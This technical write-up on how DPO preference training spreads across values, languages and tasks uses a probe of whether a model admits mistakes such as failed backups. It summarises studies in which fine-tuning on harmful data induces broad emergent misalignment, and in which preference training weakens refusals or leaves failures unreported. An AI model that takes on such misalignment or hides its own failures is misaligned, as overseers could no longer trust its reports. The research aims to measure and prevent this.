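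The division makes case families with different starting rates comparable, but it also makes the score unstable near the ends of the scale. A rise from 95% to 97.5% also scores 0.5, and with 100 test cases, one extra report at that starting rate adds 0.2. An earlier version of the formula divided by $1-a$ in both directions, so a fall from 0.95 to 0.05 would have scored −18. For Qwen-3-8B trained with DPO, the lowest score was −6.20 under the earlier formula and −0.79 under the new one. Both formulas ranked the results almost identically (correlation 0.98), as did the plain difference $a' - a$ (0.97). The choice of formula therefore affects averages much more than rank correlations.

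The scores form a value transfer matrix, with a row for each of the 49 trained values and a column for each of the 66 tested ones. Liu and colleagues computed one matrix for each combination of base model and training method. On average, training on a value produced between 26% and 42% of the possible increase in that value, depending on the combination. Effects on other values were smaller. For Qwen-3-8B with DPO, their average absolute size was 0.18, compared with 0.33 for the trained value.

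### Five ways to compare two values

To predict the matrix, the researchers computed a vector for each value and took the cosine similarity between each pair of vectors. They correlated these similarities with the transfer scores, leaving out each value's effect on itself. They compared five kinds of vector.

| Vector | How it is computed |
|---|---|
| Description embedding | A sentence-embedding model encodes the value's description |
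| Behavior embedding | The same embedding model encodes responses that follow the value and responses that oppose it; the vector is the average difference |
| Weight difference | One copy of the model learns to imitate the responses that follow the value and another the responses that oppose it; the vector is the difference in weights |
| Persona vector | The difference in mean activations between the two sets of responses |
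| Gradient direction | The average direction in which the DPO loss would push the activations at one layer |

The last four methods all used example responses that the base model wrote when instructed to follow or oppose the value. The best activation-based methods reached a correlation of 0.45, description embeddings reached 0.05, and behavior embeddings fell in between.

Descriptions of two values can mislead because they may share a topic but call for different conduct. For example, one value in the list is helping users with legal but risky choices, and another is declining to enable self-destructive patterns. Examples of behavior show the difference, since the responses help under the first value and decline under the second. This explains why the same embedding model did much better with examples than with descriptions.

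But the embedding model is a general tool for comparing texts, so it can't show which differences between responses affect the model's training. Activations may contain that information. The best measure of what they add is therefore the gap between behavior embeddings and persona vectors, which was statistically significant but much smaller than the gap between 0.05 and 0.45. Even in this comparison, the embeddings include some information from the model, because the base model wrote the responses they encode.

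Liu and colleagues also tried computing the vectors from the actual DPO training pairs. Persona vectors improved only slightly, within the margin of error, and gradient directions got significantly worse. They suggest that examples written for the purpose contrast more sharply than ordinary preference pairs. An experimenter can therefore use such examples to measure model distance without needing the training pairs.

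The 0.05 also understates what descriptions can predict, because a capable model can reason about what they mean. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 traits in three models. Claude Opus 5.5 was given the definitions of the tests, but no results, and asked to forecast how strengthening one trait would change the others. Its forecasts correlated with the effects of supervised fine-tuning at up to 0.35, and forecasts based on how the traits correlate in people reached 0.32. These figures can't be ranked against the 0.45 from Liu and colleagues, who used different traits and scores, but they are a more demanding baseline than 0.05. Some effects were still surprising, such as cooperation training making the models more willing to comply with harmful requests, when human psychology predicts the opposite.

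### What a symmetric similarity misses

The cosine similarity between two values is the same in either direction, but the transfer between them may not be. Hunter and colleagues found that making a model more spiteful changed its reasoning style far more than changing its reasoning style affected its spitefulness.

Liu and colleagues estimated the cost of ignoring direction by correlating each matrix with a symmetrized version of itself. This produced the ceiling of 0.89. The figure sounds close to 1, but it leaves room for a lot of asymmetry. If symmetrizing means averaging the two directions, and the scores in the two directions have a correlation of $r$ and equal variance, the ceiling is

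$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + r}{2}}$$

Even if the two directions were unrelated, with $r = 0$, the ceiling would be 0.71. A ceiling of 0.89 corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.58. The practical ceiling is lower because the symmetrized matrix contains the same measurement noise as the original, and no similarity computed in advance could predict that noise.

The degree of symmetry seems to depend on the training method. Hunter and colleagues used the effect of trait B on trait A to predict the effect of A on B. The correlation was 0.18 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.56 for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several of the model's own responses to a prompt and reinforces the better ones. They did not test DPO.

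The similarity between two values also can't account for changes that occur whichever value the model learns. Hunter and colleagues call these changes drift, and in one of their models, Qwen3.5-9B, drift moved behavior back toward that of the base model. If training on any value makes a model more direct, the whole directness column of the transfer matrix will be high. Subtracting each column's average would remove this effect. In a probe, researchers can use sham training to estimate how much of the drift comes from exposure to the material.

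### Scenarios that set values against each other

In a conflict scenario, a response that follows one value usually violates the other. Training on directness will therefore lower measured adherence to admitting uncertainty in scenarios where the two conflict, even if the model admits uncertainty as often as before elsewhere. These conflicts have little weight in the matrix, however. Each value appears in about 340 scenarios on average, and only five or six of them set it against any particular other value, so they make up less than 2% of the score.

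The indirect effect could be larger. If many scenarios that test caution set it against some form of helpfulness, training on one helpful value will lower the scores of many cautious values and raise the scores of other helpful ones. The design would then exaggerate the contrast between broad groups of values. Persona vectors may distinguish the same groups, so part of the 0.45 could come from a few broad contrasts.

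The researchers also left out scenarios for 116 pairs of values whose descriptions had a cosine similarity of 0.5 or more, because it is hard to write conflicts between such values. These pairs still have transfer scores from conflicts with other values, but they lack the direct conflicts that slightly lower the scores of other pairs. The omission slightly favors description embeddings, so it can't explain why they did so badly.

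An earlier pilot study by Liu, described in *may research note*, shows another way the scenarios could affect the result. Liu trained Olmo-2-7B with DPO on nine rules, such as not telling white lies, and tested how training on each rule affected the other eight. Persona vector similarity correlated with transfer at about 0.32. The vectors predicted transfer better when they were also extracted with conflict scenarios, but according to the note, this may be because the tests had the same form. The larger study avoids that problem by extracting its vectors with generic prompts. Repeating the evaluation on ordinary requests, with no competing value, would show how much the scenarios still contribute. A probe can use such requests from the start, since an agent can usually report a failed backup without giving up anything else.

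### Predicting what a dataset will do

The gradient method estimates the effect of training from the loss itself. Suppose we add a small vector $s$ to the activations at one layer while the model processes both responses in a preference pair. Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so the margin in the DPO loss is zero. The loss then falls fastest if $s$ moves in the direction

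$$u = -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial s} = \frac{\beta}{2}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial s}\Big[\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

with the derivative taken at $s = 0$. This is the change in activations that most increases the chosen response's log probability relative to the rejected one's. The average of $u$ over many pairs estimates where training will push the activations. Training actually changes the weights, so this is only an approximation.

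Liu and colleagues compared the average directions of two values. One can also compare a whole dataset with many values by taking the dot product of the dataset's average direction with each value's concept direction. The values with the largest dot products should increase the most.

Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, tried a version of this on the DPO stage of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. In place of gradients, they used the difference in activations between the chosen and rejected responses, which is cheaper to compute. For a value with direction $v$ and a dataset of $N$ pairs, the predicted change is

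$$\hat{\Delta}_v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(h(y_{w,i}) - h(y_{l,i})\big) \cdot v$$

These predictions, made without any training, correlated at 0.741 with the actual changes in the model's values. But most of the change had one cause. Safety-related values increased during supervised fine-tuning and decreased during DPO, largely because the model became less likely to refuse requests. Sun and colleagues concluded that their method was probably detecting this simpler change. A method can score well by predicting only one tendency if that tendency affects many values at once.

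The same problem could affect a probe. If the chosen responses in the arithmetic pairs are more apologetic than the rejected ones, training could make the model more apologetic in general, and transfer could then appear to follow a more specific similarity between cases. To test this, one could remove the direction for apologetic tone from the vectors, as in the comparison of case families, and check whether the remaining similarity still predicts transfer.

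Both methods also compare the chosen response only with the rejected one, not with what the model would have written on its own. Suppose both responses in every pair are more reckless than the model's usual answers, but the chosen one is less reckless than the rejected one. The methods would predict more caution, but training could make the model more reckless by moving it toward the chosen responses.

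### Sets of six values

Developers train a model on many values together, so Liu and colleagues also tested whether similarity matters for sets of values. They defined the coherence of a set as the average cosine similarity between its members' persona vectors. They drew 100,000 random sets of six values, divided the range of coherence into four equal intervals, and picked 16 sets from each. They trained Qwen-3-8B with DPO on each of the 64 sets, using 2,000 pairs per value.

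The test measured how well each model kept to a trained value under pressure. The researchers first recorded the model's response to a scenario. They then inserted a reply that violated the value, presented it as the model's own, and had the user ask for more. A robust model returns to the trained value instead of continuing like the inserted reply. The score counts only scenarios in which the model followed the value at first, so a model doesn't score higher simply by following its values more often.

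When coherence was computed from persona vectors, models trained on more coherent sets were more robust, with a correlation of 0.43. When it was computed from description embeddings, the correlation was 0.12, which could easily be chance. Two other measures of robustness gave correlations of 0.58 and 0.62 for persona vectors, and 0.14 and 0.10 for descriptions. The comparison somewhat favors persona vectors, because the researchers chose the sets to cover a wide range of coherence by that measure. The sets may have varied less in the similarity of their descriptions, which would have made a relationship harder to detect.

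These runs suggest that similarities among the trained values affect how firmly a model learns them, though they don't measure transfer to untrained behavior. A probe that trains on several kinds of mistake should therefore report how similar those kinds are in the model.

### Detoxification across languages

Li, Yong and Bach (2024) tested transfer between languages in an earlier study, *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*. They trained multilingual models with DPO on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. In each of 17 languages, they gave the models about 1,000 prompts likely to elicit toxic text and sampled 25 continuations per prompt. For mGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the probability that at least one continuation was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. For Llama3-8B, where they trained only a small set of added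 weights, it fell from 64.2% to 20.1%.

Translation keeps the meaning but changes nearly every word and often the script, so the prompts in other languages looked very different from the training data. A rule tied to particular English words couldn't explain the spread to those languages. But part of what spread may have been a neutral style rather than avoidance of toxicity, because the English and Spanish continuations in the published examples read like news reports after training.

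To find a mechanism, the researchers examined individual neurons in mGPT, each of which promotes certain tokens when active. Using a linear probe for toxicity fitted on English comments, they identified 36 neurons that promote toxic text and were active on the test prompts. Several each promoted related words in many languages. Directly lowering the activity of all 36 reduced average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. DPO on English data also made these neurons less active across the languages. This fits the linking version of concept shaping, with a concept of toxicity that the languages share.

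Li and colleagues then tested whether transfer was greater for languages that mGPT represents more like English. They took 200 prompts with translations and, at each layer, used the activations to match each translated prompt to its English original. Matching accuracy, averaged over layers, correlated at 0.73 with the percentage reduction in toxicity, which they measured on each prompt's most toxic continuation. For three other models, the correlations were 0.59, 0.66 and 0.78. With at most 17 languages, the 95% confidence interval around 0.73 runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.9.

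The study can't separate model distance from surface distance. Spanish, German and the other languages with the largest reductions share an alphabet and many related words with English. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech had the smallest reductions and also the least text in mGPT's pretraining data. A follow-up could look for languages that are close to English in the model but use a different script, and compute the partial correlation.

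Later studies have tested related questions but have not repeated this one. In *Breaking mBad!*, Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 300 non-toxic sentences in one language and measured toxicity in others. Toxicity in Aya-expanse-8B averaged 23.05 points before training. Training on Spanish lowered the average by 10.41 points and German by 9.31, while English raised it by 1.97 and Hindi by 9.57. Beniwal and colleagues attribute the differences to how similar the languages' scripts are and how much of each language was in the pretraining data.

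The English and Hindi results provide little evidence about transfer, however, because training on each language also raised toxicity in that language, so there was no improvement to spread. Training on German lowered toxicity by 12.84 points in German and 17.19 in Spanish. An important difference from DPO is that the models saw only non-toxic sentences to imitate and no toxic ones to avoid.

*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) examined resistance to harmful requests, which earlier studies had found to transfer poorly between languages. It identified internal pathways that several languages share and trained those directly. Across two models, this training let through fewer harmful requests on average than DPO and the other methods tested. The result suggests that shared representations can help safety training spread, but the study did not test whether similarity measured in advance predicts how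 much each language improves.

### How much remains unexplained

A rank correlation of 0.45 accounts for about 20% of the variation in the ranks of the transfer scores. The ceiling for a symmetric measure, 0.89, corresponds to 79%, so the best activation-based methods capture about a quarter of the variation that such a measure could. Assuming roughly normal distributions, if we compare two random pairs of values, the pair with more similar vectors will also show more transfer about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

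Much of the remaining variation is systematic. The DPO transfer matrices of the four base models correlated with one another at 0.89 to 0.93, though the models were trained on the same pairs and tested on the same scenarios, so any peculiarities of the data would appear in all four. The matrices from DPO and supervised fine-tuning, which used different data, correlated at only 0.58 to 0.69, even though the trained and tested values were the same. Transfer therefore depends on the intended value but also on the training examples and method, whose effects a similarity between two values can't capture.

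A behavioral baseline may also predict transfer better than model distance does. Hunter and colleagues used a system prompt to tell two of their three models to show one trait, and recorded how the other traits changed. These changes correlated at 0.58 with the effects of supervised fine-tuning on the same trait. Before preference training, an experimenter can tell the model to admit its mistakes, without mentioning backups, and count how many failed backups it reports. If that count predicts transfer as well as model distance does, the distance adds little to the forecast, although it may still help explain the result.

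With a correlation of 0.45, a single nearby case that fails to show transfer is weak evidence against concept shaping. An experimenter would need about 40 independent case families for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that strong at the 5% significance level. If controlling for surface distance reduced the correlation to 0.2, they would need about 200.

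## Training the model and scoring its behavior on held-out cases

If a model reports more failed backups after preference training, the preference labels may not be the cause. Further training on the same texts can change a model regardless of the labels, and two runs that differ only in random seed can produce models that behave differently. An experimenter therefore needs several runs from the same starting model.

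### Control runs

The trained run uses pairs in which the admission is labeled as the better response. The sham run uses the same pairs with random labels, and the reversed run uses pairs in which the silent continuation is labeled as better. The experimenter repeats each run with several seeds.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) shows how much shuffled-label controls can matter. The researchers added a concept's direction to a model's activations and asked the model whether it detected anything unusual. Its score was the rate of correct reports minus the rate of false alarms. A supervised version of OLMo-3.1-32B scored −11.5 points before the researchers ran DPO on 5,000 preference pairs. The score rose to +14.4 with the true labels and +0.6 with shuffled labels, and it fell to −21.8 with reversed labels. Training on true labels therefore added about 26 points and training on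 shuffled labels added about 12, so only about 14 points of the gain depended on the labels being right.

A sham run should stop at the same training step as the run it controls for. In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) trained models to match human judgments about which moral situations are alike, and trained controls on shuffled judgments. From each run, they kept the checkpoint that scored best on a validation measure of the same similarity. In Qwen3-8B, the shuffled control still lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 2.3 percentage points, compared with 11.5 for the true judgments. They note that choosing checkpoints this way let some real structure into the control.

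One sham run can't show how much sham results vary. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) randomly reassigned its preference weights ten times in each of four settings, and the true weights raised the preference margin more than any of the reassignments. If the labels made no difference, the true run would still beat all ten sham runs about one time in 11, so reaching the 5% significance level by beating every sham run takes 19 of them. Few experimenters can run that many, but even three give a rough idea of the spread.

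The reversed run helps identify changes that occur whichever response the labels favor. Taking half the difference between the trained and reversed runs cancels any shift they share. This works poorly if the model rarely admits mistakes before training, because a reporting rate of 5% can fall by only five percentage points.

The choice of seed can greatly affect a model's scores. In the most variable case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), copies of a small Llama model fine-tuned on the same data had harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82. DPO may be less sensitive to the seed. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compared five training procedures with three seeds each and found that DPO generally reduced the seed's effect. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) computed the gain from DPO separately for each of five seeds.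 The average gain on one of its measures was 0.089, with a standard deviation of 0.010. A probe can likewise compare each trained run with the sham run that has the same seed.

Repeated runs of one model give little evidence about other models. Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of their pretrained models of city maps, using 14 seeds for each. For most of them, generalization varied much less across seeds than between pretrained models.

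### Matching runs on how well they learned

Weak learning can look like poor generalization. Suppose a model admits no mistakes before training. After one training run, it admits 90% of new wrong products in chats and 45% of failed backups. After another run, the rates are 40% and 20%. The backup rates differ by 25 points, but in both runs the backup rate is half the product rate.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used supervised fine-tuning to train models on harmful data from narrow fields. They found that how well a model learned this data largely determined how misaligned its answers to unrelated questions were. In most cases, lower training loss came with more misalignment. They also tried several learning-rate schedules to see whether a model could learn risky financial advice equally well with less misalignment on unrelated questions.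 The apparent differences shrank as they added test questions.

The experimenter can save checkpoints throughout training and test each one on new wrong products in chats. Runs can then be compared at the first checkpoint where the model admits, say, 80% of these mistakes. The experimenter has to choose this target before looking at the probe set and should exclude from the comparison any trained run that never reaches it. A sham run will probably never reach the target, so it should stop after the same number of steps as its trained counterpart.

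### Margins, forced choices and generated text

The measure of behavior that takes the least compute is the log-probability margin between two fixed responses to a held-out case, one that admits the mistake and one that doesn't. It requires no sampling or judge, and it can detect a shift too small to change what the model writes. But DPO trains this same quantity, so margins can make DPO look more effective than it is. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), DPO beat supervised fine-tuning by 12 and 33 percentage points on two tests scored by log probabilities, and the paper attributes the gap to this match between training and scoring.

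A model can learn to rank nearly all its training pairs correctly while its behavior stays the same. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes attempts to teach a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests. In one attempt, the training pairs set good refusals against harmful answers the model had written, and $\beta$ was 0.1. After 153 steps of DPO, the model ranked almost every training pair correctly, with an average margin of 1.03. But when it wrote its own responses, it refused none of 16 held-out requests, and its behavior hadn't changed on four prompts from the training data either.

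If the reported margin includes the factor $\beta$, as is usual, the odds of the refusal against the harmful answer rose by a factor of $e^{10.3}$, or about 30,000. This may still not be enough to make the model refuse. If the harmful answer had a log probability of −40 before training and the refusal −60, the refusal would still be about 16,000 times less likely after training. The margin also compares complete responses written in advance, whereas a generated response depends heavily on its first tokens. If a compliant opening remains the most likely one, the model may never generate the text that training made more probable.

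The model had never learned to refuse. An experimenter who saw only the margins would have concluded that the training worked, and one who saw only the 16 held-out requests might have concluded that refusal failed to generalize. The test was also small, since a model that refuses 17% of requests would still refuse none of 16 about one time in 20. The group later trained the next generation of the model, which has the same architecture, with supervised fine-tuning on refusals, and that model refused 97.2% of 218 held-out requests.

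Checking whether the chosen response has become more likely than it was under the frozen copy can help identify a good checkpoint. In *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026), which compared 16 DPO configurations for an agent, this check was a better guide than the margin.

In a forced choice, the model sees both responses, labeled A and B, and picks one. Models may favor a position, so each case should appear in both orders, as in the DPO data of *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026). A forced choice tests whether the model recognizes the better response, but a model that picks the admission from a pair may never write one in a log. A forced choice can also use likelihoods, with the most likely of several completions counted as the model's answer. By this measure, DPO raised accuracy on held-out moral judgments to between 69% and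 78% in Li and colleagues' four models. But it also made harmful behavior easier to elicit from the same models. For Qwen3-8B, the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench rose from 26.2% to 37.6%.

Free generation should be the main measure, because it is closest to how people will use the model. The model writes several responses to each held-out case under normal sampling settings, and the experimenter reports the share that admit the mistake. Margins are a useful second measure. If they shift on failed backups but the logs don't change, the preference may have spread too weakly to affect what the model writes.

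### One set of pairs, three ways of training

In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) trained three kinds of model on the same 1,000 pairs. Each pair contained a harmful and a sound answer to a medical question, with the harmful one marked as better. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate the harmful answers and another on the pairs with DPO. They also trained a reward model built from the same Llama model.

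The researchers then tested all three on 799 new pairs from medicine and seven other fields, such as law and home repair. They counted how often the reward model scored the harmful answer higher, and how often the language models gave it a higher log probability per token. They calculated the transfer scores in the table from these rates.

| Training | Harmful answer preferred in medicine | Harmful answer preferred in other fields | Transfer score in medicine | Transfer score in other fields |
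|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 16% → 57% | 26% → 54% | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| DPO | 16% → 69% | 26% → 67% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Reward model | 0% → 99% | 0% → 86% | 0.99 | 0.86 |

The preference spread furthest in the reward model and least under supervised training. But the reward model also learned the medical preference most strongly. Its score in the other fields was 87% of its score in medicine, compared with 88% for DPO, so its wider spread seems to come from stronger learning rather than a greater tendency to generalize. The order of the methods also depends on the model. In Qwen3-8B, supervised training on the same medical pairs raised the overall preference for harmful answers from 22.5% to 46.3%, while DPO raised it only to 30.0%.

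Generated text gave different results. On eight open-ended questions, such as what to do when bored, supervised training led to misaligned answers 1.2% to 8% of the time. DPO led to none in 800 responses, even though it had shifted Llama's log probabilities further toward harm. The open-ended questions were unlike the advice pairs, which may partly explain the difference.

Puri and Prakash also trained a reward model to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers. Its preference for harmful answers rose from 0% to 9.5%, possibly because both the polite answers in training and the harmful answers in the test contained more hedging. This kind of control is a useful addition to sham training, because random labels give a model no consistent preference to learn.

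### Checking the judge

With free generation, a judge model has to decide whether each log reports the failure. The experimenter should compare its decisions with a person's in every case family, because a judge that is less accurate on logs than on chats can create or hide a difference between the two. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) studied how misalignment spreads across topics and tasks, and used a person's labels for 400 responses. The judge agreed with the person on 96% of the tutoring responses but only 88% of the summaries.

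If the judge gives a score, the rate depends on the cutoff. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) varied the cutoff for a misaligned response from 50 to 90. The rates changed, but the pattern before and after fine-tuning stayed the same.

Missing scores are easy to overlook. The judge that Menezes and colleagues used refused to score two of the six safety questions in one benchmark, whatever the response, so the averages covered only the other four. Their simpler method for detecting refusals also made errors. It marked six of 218 responses as failures to refuse, but when the researchers read them, only one was a real failure. A probe's results should include the number of unscored responses for each run and family, since training may change that number.

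### Holding out tasks as well as topics

Askin and colleagues combined each of three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with each of four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing a text and summarizing one). For each of the 12 combinations, they generated 4,100 training prompts and 400 test prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a model on harmful responses from each combination, such as summaries that leave out the warnings in the original text, and then tested every copy on all 12 combinations.

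Misalignment usually spread most to prompts with the same task, and changing the topic made less difference. Copies trained on harmful tutoring gave many more harmful answers to tutoring prompts on any topic than copies trained on critiques did. Misalignment transferred strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both can involve telling the user what to do. The training task also affected overall misalignment. For OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the average misalignment rate across all 12 task-topic combinations ranged from 24.2% after training on summaries to 62.7% after training on tutoring. It varied less by training topic, from 45.5% to 47.9%.

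The similarity of two real tasks is hard to control, so the researchers also built artificial languages and pretrained small GPT-2 models on them. Each prompt contained a task label and a sequence of hidden steps, each written as one of several short strings. The topic determined which steps could occur and which could follow one another, and the task determined which steps belonged in the answer. Every task had two valid answers, such as the last step or the first, and the researchers arbitrarily called one misaligned. They trained a model to give the aligned answers everywhere, then fine-tuned it briefly on misaligned answers for one task in one topic.

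In one of these languages, misaligned answers to the trained task rose by 84 to 93 percentage points in all five topics, including one that had almost nothing in common with the training topic. For the other five tasks, the rise ranged from about zero to 78 points. The researchers attribute the large rises to the tasks' shared reliance on the position or frequency of steps, but answers hardly changed on a task based on majority steps, which also depends on frequency. In a second language, the researchers varied the similarity of topics and tasks by degrees. Transfer fell as either became less similar to the training data, and it fell more sharply for tasks. The two similarity scales have no common unit, so this comparison depends partly on how far the researchers moved along each.

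The task label may have acted as a surface cue. Every prompt for a task contained one of the same few labels, so a model that linked misaligned answers to those labels would give them on every topic. But the labels can't explain why the behavior also spread to tasks with other labels. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and behavior may spread differently under DPO.

For a probe on admitting mistakes, training on chats with multiplication errors and testing on chats with wrong dates is therefore a weak test. The experimenter should also hold out whole tasks, such as writing logs, reviewing code and summarizing finished work. A log entry about a failed backup differs from an arithmetic chat in both topic and task. To separate the effects of topic and task, the probe set also needs logs with multiplication errors and chats in which a user asks the assistant about a backup it has just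 run.

### Adjusting for room to show the behavior

Some prompts leave little room for the behavior. A log with fixed fields for the start time, end time and file size has no place to mention a failure, so a low reporting rate there is weak evidence about transfer. Askin and colleagues call this room a prompt's EM (emergent misalignment) surface. They had Claude Opus 4.7 rate it as low, medium or high from the prompt alone. Their broad test set has 80 prompts at each level, balanced across the four tasks. After harmful fine-tuning, prompts with more room tended to get more misaligned answers.

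If prompts in some families leave more room for admitting mistakes than prompts in others, the resulting difference in admission rates can look like an effect of distance. Suppose that in every family a trained model admits 60% of its mistakes when the prompt leaves plenty of room and 20% when it leaves little. The overall admission rate will be 52% in a nearby family where 80% of prompts leave plenty of room, but 28% in a distant family where only 20% of prompts do. Calculating the rate separately for each level of room and averaging the two rates gives 40% for both families.

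The experimenter can also measure the room directly. Before training, the model receives an explicit instruction to report any mistake, and its reporting rate $c$ replaces 1 as the ceiling in the transfer score for an increase:

$$T_c = \frac{a' - a}{c - a}$$

If a model reports 10% of failures before training, 30% after it and 50% under the instruction, the adjusted score is 0.5, compared with 0.22 without the adjustment. The score is above 1 if training raises the reporting rate more than the instruction does, and it is too noisy to use if $c$ is close to $a$. Room may also be related to model distance, as open-endedness was in some of the emergent misalignment data, so the adjustment can remove part of a real effect. It is best to report results with and without the adjustment.

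### Counting families instead of prompts

Cases in the same family tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated cases. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gives the standard formula for this loss, the design effect:

$$D = 1 + \rho\,(n - 1)$$

Here $n$ is the number of cases per family and $\rho$ is the correlation between cases in the same family. Dividing the total number of cases by $D$ gives the number of independent cases that would estimate the average rate just as precisely. The table uses $\rho = 0.3$.

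| Families | Cases per family | Total cases | Equivalent independent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 64 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 65 |
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 127 |

The amount of evidence is proportional to the number of families, and it barely increases when the number of cases per family doubles. With 20 families, even an unlimited number of cases would provide only as much evidence as 67 independent cases.

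Repeated responses to one prompt are also not independent data points. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, cites earlier work in which standard errors that accounted for repeated sampling could be more than three times as large as the usual ones. Nadaf notes that one set of 195 test items contained only 75 separate groups of prompts. A probe should therefore average over the responses to each case, then over the cases in each family and over the seeds. This leaves one transfer score per family to correlate with model distance, so three seeds and 20 families give 20 data points rather than 60.

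The usual corrections for grouped data are also unreliable with few groups. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 groups and reports that with 11 to 20, tests at the 5% level give false positives 8% to 12% of the time. A permutation test is safer. The experimenter shuffles the model distances among the families thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled data give a correlation at least as strong as the real one. Shuffling only among families with similar surface distances helps control for surface distance.

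A family's starting rate limits how much it can change, so families with middling or low starting rates are more informative. But if the experimenter selects families for low measured rates, some will have scored low by chance and will rise on a second test without any training. Measuring the starting rate again on a fresh set of responses from the untrained model avoids this bias. The sham run provides another baseline. If the untrained model reports 20% of failures, the sham-trained model 30% and the trained model 60%, the transfer score is 0.5 relative to the untrained model but 0.43 relative to the sham-trained one.

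## Measuring what the training changed inside the model

If a model reports more failed backups after preference training, the experimenter can't tell from its logs whether training linked the behavior to an existing concept or changed the concept. To find out, the experimenter compares activations in the untrained, trained and sham-trained models.

All three models have to process exactly the same text. If each model wrote its own log, the trained model's log would contain more admissions, and its activations would differ because the words differed. Let $h_0(x)$ be the activation for case $x$ before training and $h_1(x)$ the activation after training, at the same layer and token. The shift is

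$$\delta(x) = h_1(x) - h_0(x)$$

The experimenter also needs to use the untrained model to compute a mistake direction from the prompts and an admission direction from the responses. The table shows what each account predicts, though real results will be less clear-cut.

| Measure | Output patching | Behavior linked to an existing concept | Concept changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of failed backups along the mistake direction | Same as sham training | Same as sham training | Larger than sham training |
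| Shift along the admission direction as the response begins | Only where the cue is present | In all families with a mistake | In all families with a mistake |
| Similarity of shifts on training cases and held-out mistakes | Low where the cue is missing | High | High |
| Rotation of the mistake direction | Little | Little | Sometimes large |
| Effect of the mistake direction on admissions | Stronger only where the cue is present | Stronger in all families | Varies |

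### Shift along a direction fixed in advance

Let $u$ be the mistake direction, scaled to length 1. The shift of case $x$ along it is $s(x) = \delta(x) \cdot u$. A positive average for failed backups isn't enough, because training may have moved every log the same way. The experimenter therefore subtracts the average shift for successful backups, then subtracts the same difference under sham training:

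$$E = \big(\bar{s}_{\text{failed}} - \bar{s}_{\text{successful}}\big)_{\text{trained}} - \big(\bar{s}_{\text{failed}} - \bar{s}_{\text{successful}}\big)_{\text{sham}}$$

Suppose failed backups shift by 1.4 units in the trained model and successful ones by 0.9, while the sham-trained model shifts them by 0.3 and 0.2. Then $E$ is 0.4. If the two kinds of backup were 2 units apart before training, the labels widened the gap by a fifth. This would be evidence that training changed the concept, because the model would separate failures from successes more strongly before it writes anything.

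Repeating the calculation with the admission direction, at the first tokens of the response, shows whether the model is about to admit a mistake. A shift along this direction, with no change along the mistake direction, is consistent with a new link. If the shift appears only in arithmetic chats, it is also consistent with output patching.

### The Value Axis

*The Value Axis* applied this kind of measure to DPO. The researchers built their axis from 300 synthetic conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and the user replies only "+1" or "-1". In the first paragraph written after the assistant had worked out the rule, they found the point where the text satisfies the rule, then subtracted the average activation before that point from the average after it. On 25 new rules, the axis separated the two parts of the paragraph with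 an AUROC above 0.95.

The axis tracks the model's confidence in its current course. Pushing Qwen3-8B toward the high end made it correct itself less often on competition mathematics and write code with fewer comments. Pushing it toward the low end had the opposite effects.

For each of the 50 models trained to pick a preferred word, the researchers inserted each option in turn as the assistant's answer and recorded its position on the axis. Across 160 test prompts per model, the preferred word ranked highest in 21% of trials before training, close to chance, and in 36.2% after. The rate rose in 44 of the 50 models. The researchers also trained ten models to avoid a word, and that word ranked lowest in 21.9% of trials before training and 27.3% after.

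The change carried over to ordinary sentences. The researchers wrote 20 sentences for each preferred word, such as one about accordion players on cruise ships, and presented them as the assistant's own text. The preferred word rose on the axis about 25 times as much as the other 49 words, which served as controls. This ratio can be large because the control words hardly moved, so it reveals little about the size of the effect. But the controls rule out a general rise for all words in the trained models.

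Training a preference about words also affected an unrelated task, coding. The researchers gave 20 of the models 225 programming problems and asked them to use a particular word when naming functions and variables. When that word was the preferred one, the models wrote fewer lines, comments and type hints (labels that state what kind of data a variable holds). Control words made little difference. Eleven models trained to avoid a word wrote longer code with more comments when they used it. Steering along the axis affected coding in the same way.

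The value axis seems to reflect how confident the model is after giving the rewarded answer, rather than how desirable it finds a word, and may have little to do with why it gives that answer. The researchers built a second direction by comparing paragraphs written just before and just after the first positive feedback. After DPO, the preferred word ranked higher on this second direction even in the user's list of options. Steering an option in the list along this direction raised the rate at which the untrained model chose it from 37.7% to 44.1%. Steering along the value axis there did not raise the rate.

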